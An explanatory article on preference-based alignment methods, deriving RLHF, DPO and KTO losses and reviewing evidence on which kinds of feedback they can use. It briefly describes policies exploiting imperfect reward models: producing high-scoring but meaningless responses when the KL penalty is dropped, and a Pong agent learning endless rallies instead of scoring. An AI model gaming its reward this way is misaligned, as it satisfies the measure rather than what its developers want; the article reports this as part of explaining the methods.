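# Whether preference-based alignment methods can learn from any kind of feedback

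## What feedback do alignment methods learn from, and why did they start with pairs?

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on judgements of its responses, whereas earlier training gave it only text to imitate. Usually, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many methods that use other feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a single response, a score out of five, or the result of a software test. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that needs only good-or-bad labels, and notes that researchers often discuss human feedback only as preferences, even though it can take many forms.

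Models go through other training before they learn from preferences. After pretraining, a model only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition November 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and may simply continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model to imitate example answers. But somebody has to write those answers, and the basic argument for learning from judgements is that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

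### How RLHF uses comparisons

A model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Developers measure how far the policy has moved by comparing it with the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning.

In classic RLHF, labellers first compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a *reward model* to their choices. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To get from choices to numbers it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

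$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means finding the $r$ that makes the labellers' actual choices most probable.

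The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to score higher. The full objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge, so it penalizes drift, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those that labellers saw. Without it, the policy can produce responses whose scores are high but meaningless, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

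InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, set the three-stage pattern for training. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and finally 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

This pipeline uses pairs only to fit the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage needs a number for each response, but that number can come from any source. In mathematics and code, developers now routinely use a program to check the answer and supply the reward. The technical need for pairs therefore comes from a newer family of methods, discussed next, that dropped the reward model.

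### Why direct methods needed two responses

The founding method of that family is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains the policy straight from the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts by asking which policy would maximise the objective above, for any given reward. For one prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

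$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] \;=\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big] - \log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

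The obstacle is the rescaling constant $Z(x)$, the *partition function*, which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of a hundred tokens each, too many to add up, and estimating the sum by sampling takes a lot of compute.

A response's *implied reward* under a policy $\pi$ is the logarithm of how much more likely that policy makes it than the reference model does:

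$$h_{\pi}(x,y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Write $h^*$ for the implied reward under the best policy, $\pi^*$. Now solve for the true reward, and subtract one response's reward from another's for the same prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,\big[h^*(x,y_1) - h^*(x,y_2)\big]$$

$Z(x)$ has gone, because it depends on the prompt and both responses share the prompt. And the difference in rewards is exactly what the Bradley-Terry model runs on. Put the second line into it, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, so that $h^*$ becomes $h_\theta$, and the DPO loss follows, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

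$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

It uses only probabilities that the two models can compute for a given text. Training raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues raised one probability and lowered the other without this weighting, the model could degenerate. Given a forum post to summarise, it repeated the word "when" over and over.

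A small invented example shows what goes wrong when feedback covers only one response. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If $\beta$ is 1, then $Z$ is about 1.73, and the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of roughly 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The implied rewards are about 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55, each too low by $\log Z$, or about 0.55. The gap between A and B is still 1, so comparing them gives the correct result. But a labeller who calls any response with a true reward above 0.5 "good" would approve of A, even though its implied reward is below that threshold. Because the error varies from prompt to prompt, changing the threshold by a fixed amount doesn't solve the problem.

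Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings of any number of responses to the same prompt, and the partition function $Z(x)$ still cancels. A good response to one prompt and a bad response to another don't make a usable pair, because each prompt has its own $Z(x)$. This obstacle is specific to this derivation. Later methods estimate the partition function or replace it, as KTO does with a reference point.

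A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every possible response to a prompt changes no comparison. Comparisons therefore can't show whether both responses were excellent or both were dreadful. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative. Losing this information doesn't affect the regularised objective, because the same addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It matters only when someone wants to know whether a response is good enough.

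Researchers had strong enough technical reasons to use pairs that they created them from scores. In one of the DPO experiments, on writing film reviews with positive sentiment, a sentiment classifier provided the "true reward", so every response already had a score. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the scores to create six pairs per opening.

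### Are people better at comparing than at scoring?

The preference for pairs is older than DPO, and the original reason for it had to do with people. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the field back to systems that learned from rewards a human trainer gave directly, and date the shift toward comparisons to 2011.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made comparisons the standard. They showed people two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. They asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to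 give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

That was an observation from running the project, and the paper does not quantify it. In a separate test, the team replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, and fitted the reward model either to the program's comparisons or to its exact scores. On the robotics tasks comparisons worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. So part of the advantage of comparisons did not depend on human inconsistency, and it disappeared when the scale of the rewards was restricted.

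Controlled evidence about people has to come from outside machine learning. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, with 100 people on each. Some participants gave numbers and others compared items two at a time. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that both groups could be tested the same way. Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than converted scores on all seven tasks, including 17% against 46% for distances between cities and 6% against 18% for areas of circles. Comparing also took less time, from about a quarter to three quarters as long as scoring.

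This result is surprising because scores contain comparisons, so one would expect asking for scores to provide at least as much information. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) also lists problems that scoring introduces, such as personal biases that may shift over time and habits of marking generously or cautiously. Someone comparing two items can judge them against each other, without a separate scale.

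Still, the evidence for applying this to chatbots is weaker than the averages suggest. The task most like judging a chatbot's prose was rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and it had the smallest gap of the seven, at 29% against 31%. "Error" here meant disagreement between participants, since taglines have no right answer. Each comparison also yields only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more. The same paper's theoretical analysis finds that comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. The paper therefore doesn't support a general rule in favour of pairs, and it recommends testing both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

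Alignment methods also kept using pairs out of habit. Several early language-model projects collected richer judgements and then simplified them. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes projects that gathered scores from 1 to 5, or full rankings, and often reduced them to a chosen and a rejected response because such data are easy to optimise. Anthropic's early labellers marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred. In April 2026, Song's *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* still called pairwise training the dominant paradigm in alignment tuning.

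### The kinds of feedback

Pairs are one of many kinds of feedback. Suppose a model is given the prompt "Write a polite note to my landlord, under 50 words, saying that the boiler has broken" and produces one or more notes, labelled A, B and C.

| Kind of feedback | Example | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | The tenant reads A and B and picks A | A beats B |
| Ranking | The tenant puts the notes in the order C, A, B | An order over three responses |
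| Binary label | The tenant presses thumbs-up under A | A is good |
| Score | The tenant gives A four out of five | A number for A |
| Written comment | "Say how long it has been broken" | Text about A |
| Edit | The tenant changes "Dear Sir" to "Hi Anna" | A and a corrected A |
| Demonstration | The tenant writes a note from scratch | A response to imitate |
| Implicit feedback | The tenant copies A and leaves, or asks for another version | A record of behaviour |
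| Automatic check | A program counts the words in A | Pass or fail |

Some of these kinds of feedback can be converted into others. An edit becomes a pair if one assumes that the tenant prefers the corrected note to the original. An automatic check yields a pair whenever one note passes and another fails. Two scores become a pair if you keep their order and discard the size of the gap, and a score becomes a binary label once someone sets a pass mark. Song therefore treats judging a response and turning the judgement into a training signal as separate stages, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

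The second stage is easy for a button press but takes much more work for subtler feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as translating what the interface recorded into a target (which response, or which part of it) and a value. Its simplest example for language is a sentiment classifier that turns a remark into −1, 0 or +1. The classifier might turn "Say how long it has been broken" into −1, which the developer can use, but that number leaves out what the tenant wanted added, the only useful part of the remark.

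### Three meanings of "can use"

Claims that a method "can use" some kind of feedback tend to run together three different things.

In one sense, a method can learn from a signal if its algorithm *accepts* the signal, meaning that the loss can take it as input. This condition is easy to meet. The DPO loss is well defined even if coin flips decide which response counts as chosen. A translation step can also turn nearly anything a person does into a number, so nearly any feedback qualifies.

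Another is that the signal *identifies* what people want: given enough of it, one could work out which responses they would favour. If the Bradley-Terry model is true and the comparisons cover enough responses, pairs determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant doesn't affect the best policy. But the model assumes a single hidden reward behind all the choices, when the labellers may be many people who want different things. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists the idea that pairwise preferences can stand in for human values among the field's presumptions. Metz and colleagues point out a different problem with thumbs-up buttons. When rating is optional, choosing to rate at all suggests a strong reaction, so the ratings collected are not a fair sample of opinion.

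A method can accept uninformative feedback and be unable to use informative feedback. DPO can train on pairs labeled by coin flips, even though those labels reveal nothing about what anyone prefers. It can't train directly on the written comment in which the tenant said exactly what was missing from the note, because its loss only takes pairs of responses with one marked as preferred.

The last is that training on the signal improves the model's behaviour, which only an experiment can settle. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the game Pong, the comparisons came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels had no errors, and the method accepted them. But in one variant the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent could play, and the reward model learned only part of what the game rewards. The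 agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

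## How does KTO learn from single good-or-bad labels?

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a policy on examples that each consist of a prompt, one response, and a label of good or bad. These labels are much easier to get than comparisons. In the post that announced the method, *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh argues that every company already has records of customer interactions that it can sort into good and bad, for instance by whether a sale followed.

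With only one response per prompt, the partition function no longer cancels as it does in DPO. KTO avoids this problem by comparing each response with a *reference point*, an estimate of the typical implied reward of the policy's responses. The reference point, like the method's name, comes from a theory of how people judge gambles.

### Prospect theory

Classical decision theory holds that a rational person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now. Changes matter less the further they are from that point, so the difference between gaining $100 and gaining $200 feels larger than the difference between gaining $1,100 and gaining $1,200. This is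 called *diminishing sensitivity*. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula to this pattern. Write $g$ for the distance of an outcome from the reference point, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. The subjective value is then

$$v(g) = g^{\alpha} \;\text{ for gains}, \qquad v(g) = -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} \;\text{ for losses}$$

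An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, and a $\lambda$ above 1 produces loss aversion. The data came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money over three one-hour sessions. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25. With those values, winning $100 is worth about 58 units, winning $200 about 106, and losing $100 about −129. The students' answers also showed loss aversion directly, since to accept a coin flip that might lose them $100, they wanted a possible win of $202 (the median answer).

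In the theory, people also give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. The students valued a 10% chance of winning $50 at $9, although it pays $5 on average, and a 90% chance at $37, although it pays $45. KTO leaves out this weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses that a language model could give.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues first used prospect theory to describe methods that already existed. They defined a family of objectives, *human-aware losses* or HALOs, which treat a response roughly as the theory treats a sum of money, with the implied reward in place of dollars. An objective belongs to the family if it has the form

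$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the implied reward $h_\theta$ times a scaling factor, and $v$ is a value function that never decreases. $Q$ is a distribution over responses whose average implied reward is the reference point. The coefficient $a$ can be any nonzero number and may differ between examples. $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data.

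DPO fits this form, because the expression becomes the DPO loss when the scaling factor is $\beta$, the value function is $\log\sigma$, $a$ is −1, and $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected response. DPO therefore uses the rejected response as the reference point and treats the chosen response as a gain or loss relative to it. This only partly matches human psychology, because in prospect theory sensitivity to further losses fades as losses grow, whereas $\log\sigma$ gets steeper until it is almost a straight line. The difference has consequences for mislabelled data.

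When the policy equals the reference model, every implied reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whatever that shared model is. A loss that fails this quick test is not human-aware. The supervised fine-tuning loss fails because it depends on the probabilities themselves rather than on how far they have moved from the reference model's.

The definition of a value function is very loose. A straight line qualifies because it never decreases, even though it has neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether being human-aware matters by comparing two human-aware methods with two that are not. The human-aware methods did significantly better only on models of 13 billion parameters or more. The four methods differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one property, and the team writes that nobody can say human-aware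 methods are better in all settings.

One of the human-aware methods in that test was a simplified, offline version of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Instead of learned rewards, it used +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, yet it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, at 30 billion parameters. This side result mattered more for KTO because it suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough if the loss had the right shape.

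### The KTO loss

KTO is the human-aware loss that Ethayarajh and colleagues then built for such labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(x,y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

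The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good ("desirable") responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ("undesirable") ones. The $\lambda_y$ at the front only keeps the loss from going negative.

The implied reward $h_\theta$ is the same quantity as in DPO. It starts at zero for every response because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. An implied reward of 5 means that the policy makes the response $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely as the reference model does. In a 500-token response, a 1% average increase in the probability of each token is enough to produce this change.

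The reference point $z_0$ is, by definition, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the policy's own responses. This choice has a mathematical advantage that links back to the partition function. For the best policy under the RLHF objective, the implied reward is $r/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Averaging that over the policy's responses gives $z_0$, and subtracting one from the other leaves

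$$h^*(x,y) - z_0 = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ now cancels without a second response from the dataset. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the best policy earns an average reward of about 0.74. A's reward is 0.26 above this reference point, while B's and C's are 0.74 and 1.74 below it, so the formula now agrees with a labeller who approves only of A. But "good" here means better than what the policy usually produces. A labeller who also approves of B because it meets some fixed standard is using a different definition. The cancellation also holds only at the best policy, which KTO training is not guaranteed to reach.

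KTO uses the logistic function $\sigma$ in place of the 1992 power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. The logistic function flattens on both sides of the reference point, which preserves diminishing sensitivity, and $\beta$ controls how soon it flattens. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe $\beta$ as the degree of risk aversion. In practice it works much like $\beta$ in DPO. They recommend values from 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have been through supervised fine-tuning, and 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that have not.

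With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$, and both weights at 1, a response with an implied reward of 5 is 3 above the reference point, and $\sigma(0.1 \times 3)$ is 0.57. If the label is good, the loss is $1 - 0.57 = 0.43$, and training lowers it by making the response more likely. If the label is bad, the loss is 0.57, and training lowers it by making the response less likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that $z_0$ pushes the policy to learn what specifically makes a response good. They reason that if the policy raises the probability of a good response by moving far from the reference model in general, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not fall. But the training code treats $z_0$ as a fixed number when it computes each update, so $z_0$ affects only how strongly each example counts, and no update works directly to keep it low.

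KTO treats good and bad responses differently because its reference point, $z_0$, is a KL divergence, which is never negative. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) observes that KTO pushes the implied reward of a good response above zero, but the implied reward of a bad response only has to fall below $z_0$, so it can stay positive. If $z_0 = 2$, a bad response with an implied reward of 1 is already on the correct side, even though the policy makes it 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Training still pushes that reward down, but not because the response is more likely than it was at the start.

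### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ as defined would mean sampling new responses from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses responses in the current batch, the small group of examples that the training code processes together. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response, and averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs:

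$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_\theta(x_i, y_{i+1})\Big)$$

A batch might contain four prompts that ask for a note to a landlord, the capital of France, a poem, and a bug fix. The code calculates how much more likely the policy has become to answer the landlord request with "Paris", the question about France with the poem, and so on. If the four implied rewards are 3, −1, 2 and 4, the estimate is their average, 2, and all four examples use it. If the average is negative, the estimate is zero.

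KTO uses mismatched pairs because they give a better idea than matched pairs of how far the policy has drifted in general. The matched responses are in the dataset because they were notably good or bad, so training tends to give them extreme implied rewards.

The estimate is still biased. Replacing negative averages with zero pushes it upward, which Ethayarajh and colleagues accept in return for less noise. The policy may also learn to make bad responses unlikely after any prompt, including prompts they weren't written for, which can push the estimate downward. Because the whole batch shares one number while $Z(x)$ differs from prompt to prompt, the cancellation described above no longer holds.

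The team defends the estimate by arguing that people's own reference points are biased in a similar way, since people judge against whatever they have recently seen. No experiment supports this analogy. There is stronger practical evidence that even a rough estimate helps, because when the team fixed $z_0$ at zero in one set-up, scores fell by about four points on two reasoning benchmarks.

Developers can safely set $z_0$ to zero, which saves computation, if they have already fine-tuned the model on the same responses that KTO will treat as good and they use that fine-tuned model as the reference model. The policy then has little left to learn from the good examples. It mostly moves probability away from the bad ones and spreads it widely, and the estimated divergence soon approaches zero anyway. If developers skip fine-tuning, or fine-tune on other data, they need to estimate $z_0$.

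Because KTO relies on mismatched pairs, batch size matters more than usual. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, requires more than one example per device for the standard loss. It advises at least four per step, because fewer give a poor estimate of the KL term even if the total batch is large. The trainer also offers a loss without the KL term, for when the good responses are better than what the model would produce by default.

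### Mislabelled and difficult examples

To see how strongly each example affects training, write $z$ for the distance from the reference point, $h_\theta - z_0$. The gradient of the KTO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $d(y)$ is −1 for a good response and +1 for a bad one. The last factor is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make the response likelier. Training moves against the gradient, so it always raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ determines how hard it pushes. With $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$ and equal weights of 1, it behaves like this:

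| Implied reward | Loss if good | Loss if bad | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −48 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.024 |
| 52 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.0007 |

At an implied reward of 52, the push is about 37 times weaker than at 5. This makes sense for an example labeled good, since the policy has already learned it, but an example labeled bad also has almost no effect, even though its loss is near the maximum. By contrast, when the policy ranks a pair wrongly by the same margin of 50, DPO's push is about 0.1, roughly 150 times stronger than KTO's.

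Ethayarajh and colleagues think this may help, because real feedback contains many mistakes. Suppose a user accidentally hits thumbs-down on a response that training on thousands of other examples has made much more likely. The conflict suggests that the label is wrong, and KTO largely ignores it. But if the policy has learned a popular misconception and a well-informed user marks down a response that repeats it, KTO largely ignores that label too. The loss contains only the implied reward and the label, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may therefore fail to learn difficult but necessary examples, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta$ at 0.01, an implied reward of 52 still receives 94% of the maximum push for that setting.

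Ethayarajh's lecture slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, summarise the result as KTO not learning from data that is too difficult. This slightly overstates the theorem, which shows only that an example's push tends to zero as its implied reward tends to infinity in either direction. At the start of training, every implied reward and $z_0$ are zero, so every example, even a mislabelled one, begins with the strongest push its weight allows. KTO can discount a mislabelled example only after other examples have moved the policy far enough in the opposite direction, so it offers little protection if mistakes are common or consistent.

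Whether the vanishing gradient helps overall is an empirical question. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried replacing their loss with a logarithmic one that, like DPO's, keeps a strong gradient on badly misjudged examples, and scores on the same two reasoning benchmarks fell by 9 and 11 points. This supports their design, though the result comes from one model trained on one dataset. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) instead trains the policy as a classifier that separates good responses from bad, using the implied reward as its output, and shows that this indirectly minimises the DPO loss. This rival method's loss is logarithmic, so a response with a bad label and a very high implied reward keeps a strong gradient. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) cites this as an advantage over KTO.

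If KTO weights good and bad labels equally, a good label and a bad label on the same response cancel, because they push equally hard in opposite directions. If 60 people approve of a response and 40 disapprove, the effect is the same as 20 approvals. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for people who disagree about which of two responses is better. When each person's preferred response is labelled good and the other bad, the optimal KTO policy always gives the response that the majority prefers. DPO's optimal policy, by contrast, can favour the minority's choice. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a 60–40 split, it does so if the reference model made that response more than about 58 times as likely as the other.

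The KTO paper presents this as an advantage of KTO in the worst case, but a majority of 51% leads to the same final policy as a majority of 99%, so the policy doesn't reflect the strength of the consensus. The paper's impact statement acknowledges that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Weighting good and bad labels

Real feedback is rarely balanced. A customer service bot might collect ten complaints for every compliment, and without a correction the complaints would dominate training. KTO handles this with the two weights. If the data contain $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights such that

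$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

With 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones, one sets $\lambda_U$, the weight on each bad example, to 1 and $\lambda_D$, the weight on each good example, to between 10 and 15. The good examples then have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 10,000 good examples and 1,000 bad ones, $\lambda_D$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_U$ goes to between about 6.7 and 10. The weights correct only for the number of examples of each kind, so in the first case a bad example mislabeled as good also counts 10 to 15 times as much as one labeled correctly.

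The range is a rule of thumb from experiments, and the best ratio depended on the data. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on a mixture of three human feedback datasets, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements. Hugging Face advises staying between these two ratios. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving bad examples more total weight may work better for tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

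This advice fits poorly with the theory behind KTO. The weights replace the loss aversion coefficient, which was 2.25 for the median student, but both are 1 by default, so KTO has no loss aversion unless they are changed. The recommended range favors gains, which the KTO paper attributes to benchmarks rewarding good answers more than they penalize bad ones. The weights also depend on the label, not on whether the response is currently above or below the reference point, so they match prospect theory's loss aversion only once training has put every good response above that point and every bad one below it.

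KTO keeps the reference point and diminishing sensitivity from prospect theory. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) restored the distortion of probabilities. It modified KTO, DPO and a reinforcement learning method by limiting how far the change in any one token's probability could count and by regularly updating the reference model to follow the policy. On instruction-following, the modified methods trained on a fixed dataset performed about as well as the originals trained on fresh responses. But most of the gain came from updating the reference model. That is a weaker test of the psychology than the limit on token probabilities, which Liu and colleagues derive from the way people perceive chance. They also accept that a theory developed for money may not extend to generated text. The case for KTO's loss therefore rests on how well it trains models, and the psychology is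 better understood as the source of the idea.

### What its creators claimed about other feedback

Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that KTO uses binary labels directly. A thumbs-up marks a response as good, a thumbs-down marks it as bad, and the loss uses these labels without further conversion. The broader claim that KTO made it possible to learn from almost any feedback goes well beyond what they wrote.

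To convert pairwise preferences into single labels, the KTO researchers counted every chosen response as good and every rejected one as bad. They call this assumption naive, since the rejected response may be acceptable and the chosen one may be poor, and they expect a more careful conversion to work better.

For feedback given as scores, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" says the simplest approach is to set a threshold and give more weight to scores of high magnitude. If tenants rate notes to their landlords from one to five, a developer might count fours and fives as good and the rest as bad, then give the ones and fives double weight. The loss receives only a label and a weight, and the developer chooses the threshold. The paper says a human-aware loss for scores could be designed from first principles, but leaves this to future work, along with feedback on several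 qualities at once and fairer ways of resolving disagreement. The loss can't use written comments or edits unless someone first turns them into labels.

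## Do single labels train a model as well as pairs do?

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected good-or-bad labels to be a weaker signal than comparisons, but they designed KTO in the hope that having more labels, which are cheap, could make up for this. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO even without extra data. Two years later, a study that tuned its methods more thoroughly found that pairwise losses usually did better than losses like KTO's. Because both teams started from preference pairs, their results are mainly evidence about whether a developer who already has pairs loses anything by splitting them into single labels.

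### KTO's experiments in 2024

In the broadest experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models on a mixture of three datasets of human preferences. Four were Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and three were from Meta's original Llama family, with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The DPO models were trained on whole pairs, and the KTO models on the same pairs split into separate good and bad examples. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to new prompts with reference answers from the datasets. People had written many of the reference answers, so winning even half the comparisons was difficult.

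After supervised fine-tuning, a step most developers include, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Response length may explain part of KTO's advantage, because DPO models that had skipped fine-tuning tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept responses at roughly their original length.

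The team also trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, with one pass through UltraFeedback, the dataset of AI judgements. For one version of KTO, they kept only one response from each pair, which halved the data.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one response per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
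| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is not typical. The two methods were within a point of each other on knowledge and programming, and KTO did worse on TydiQA.

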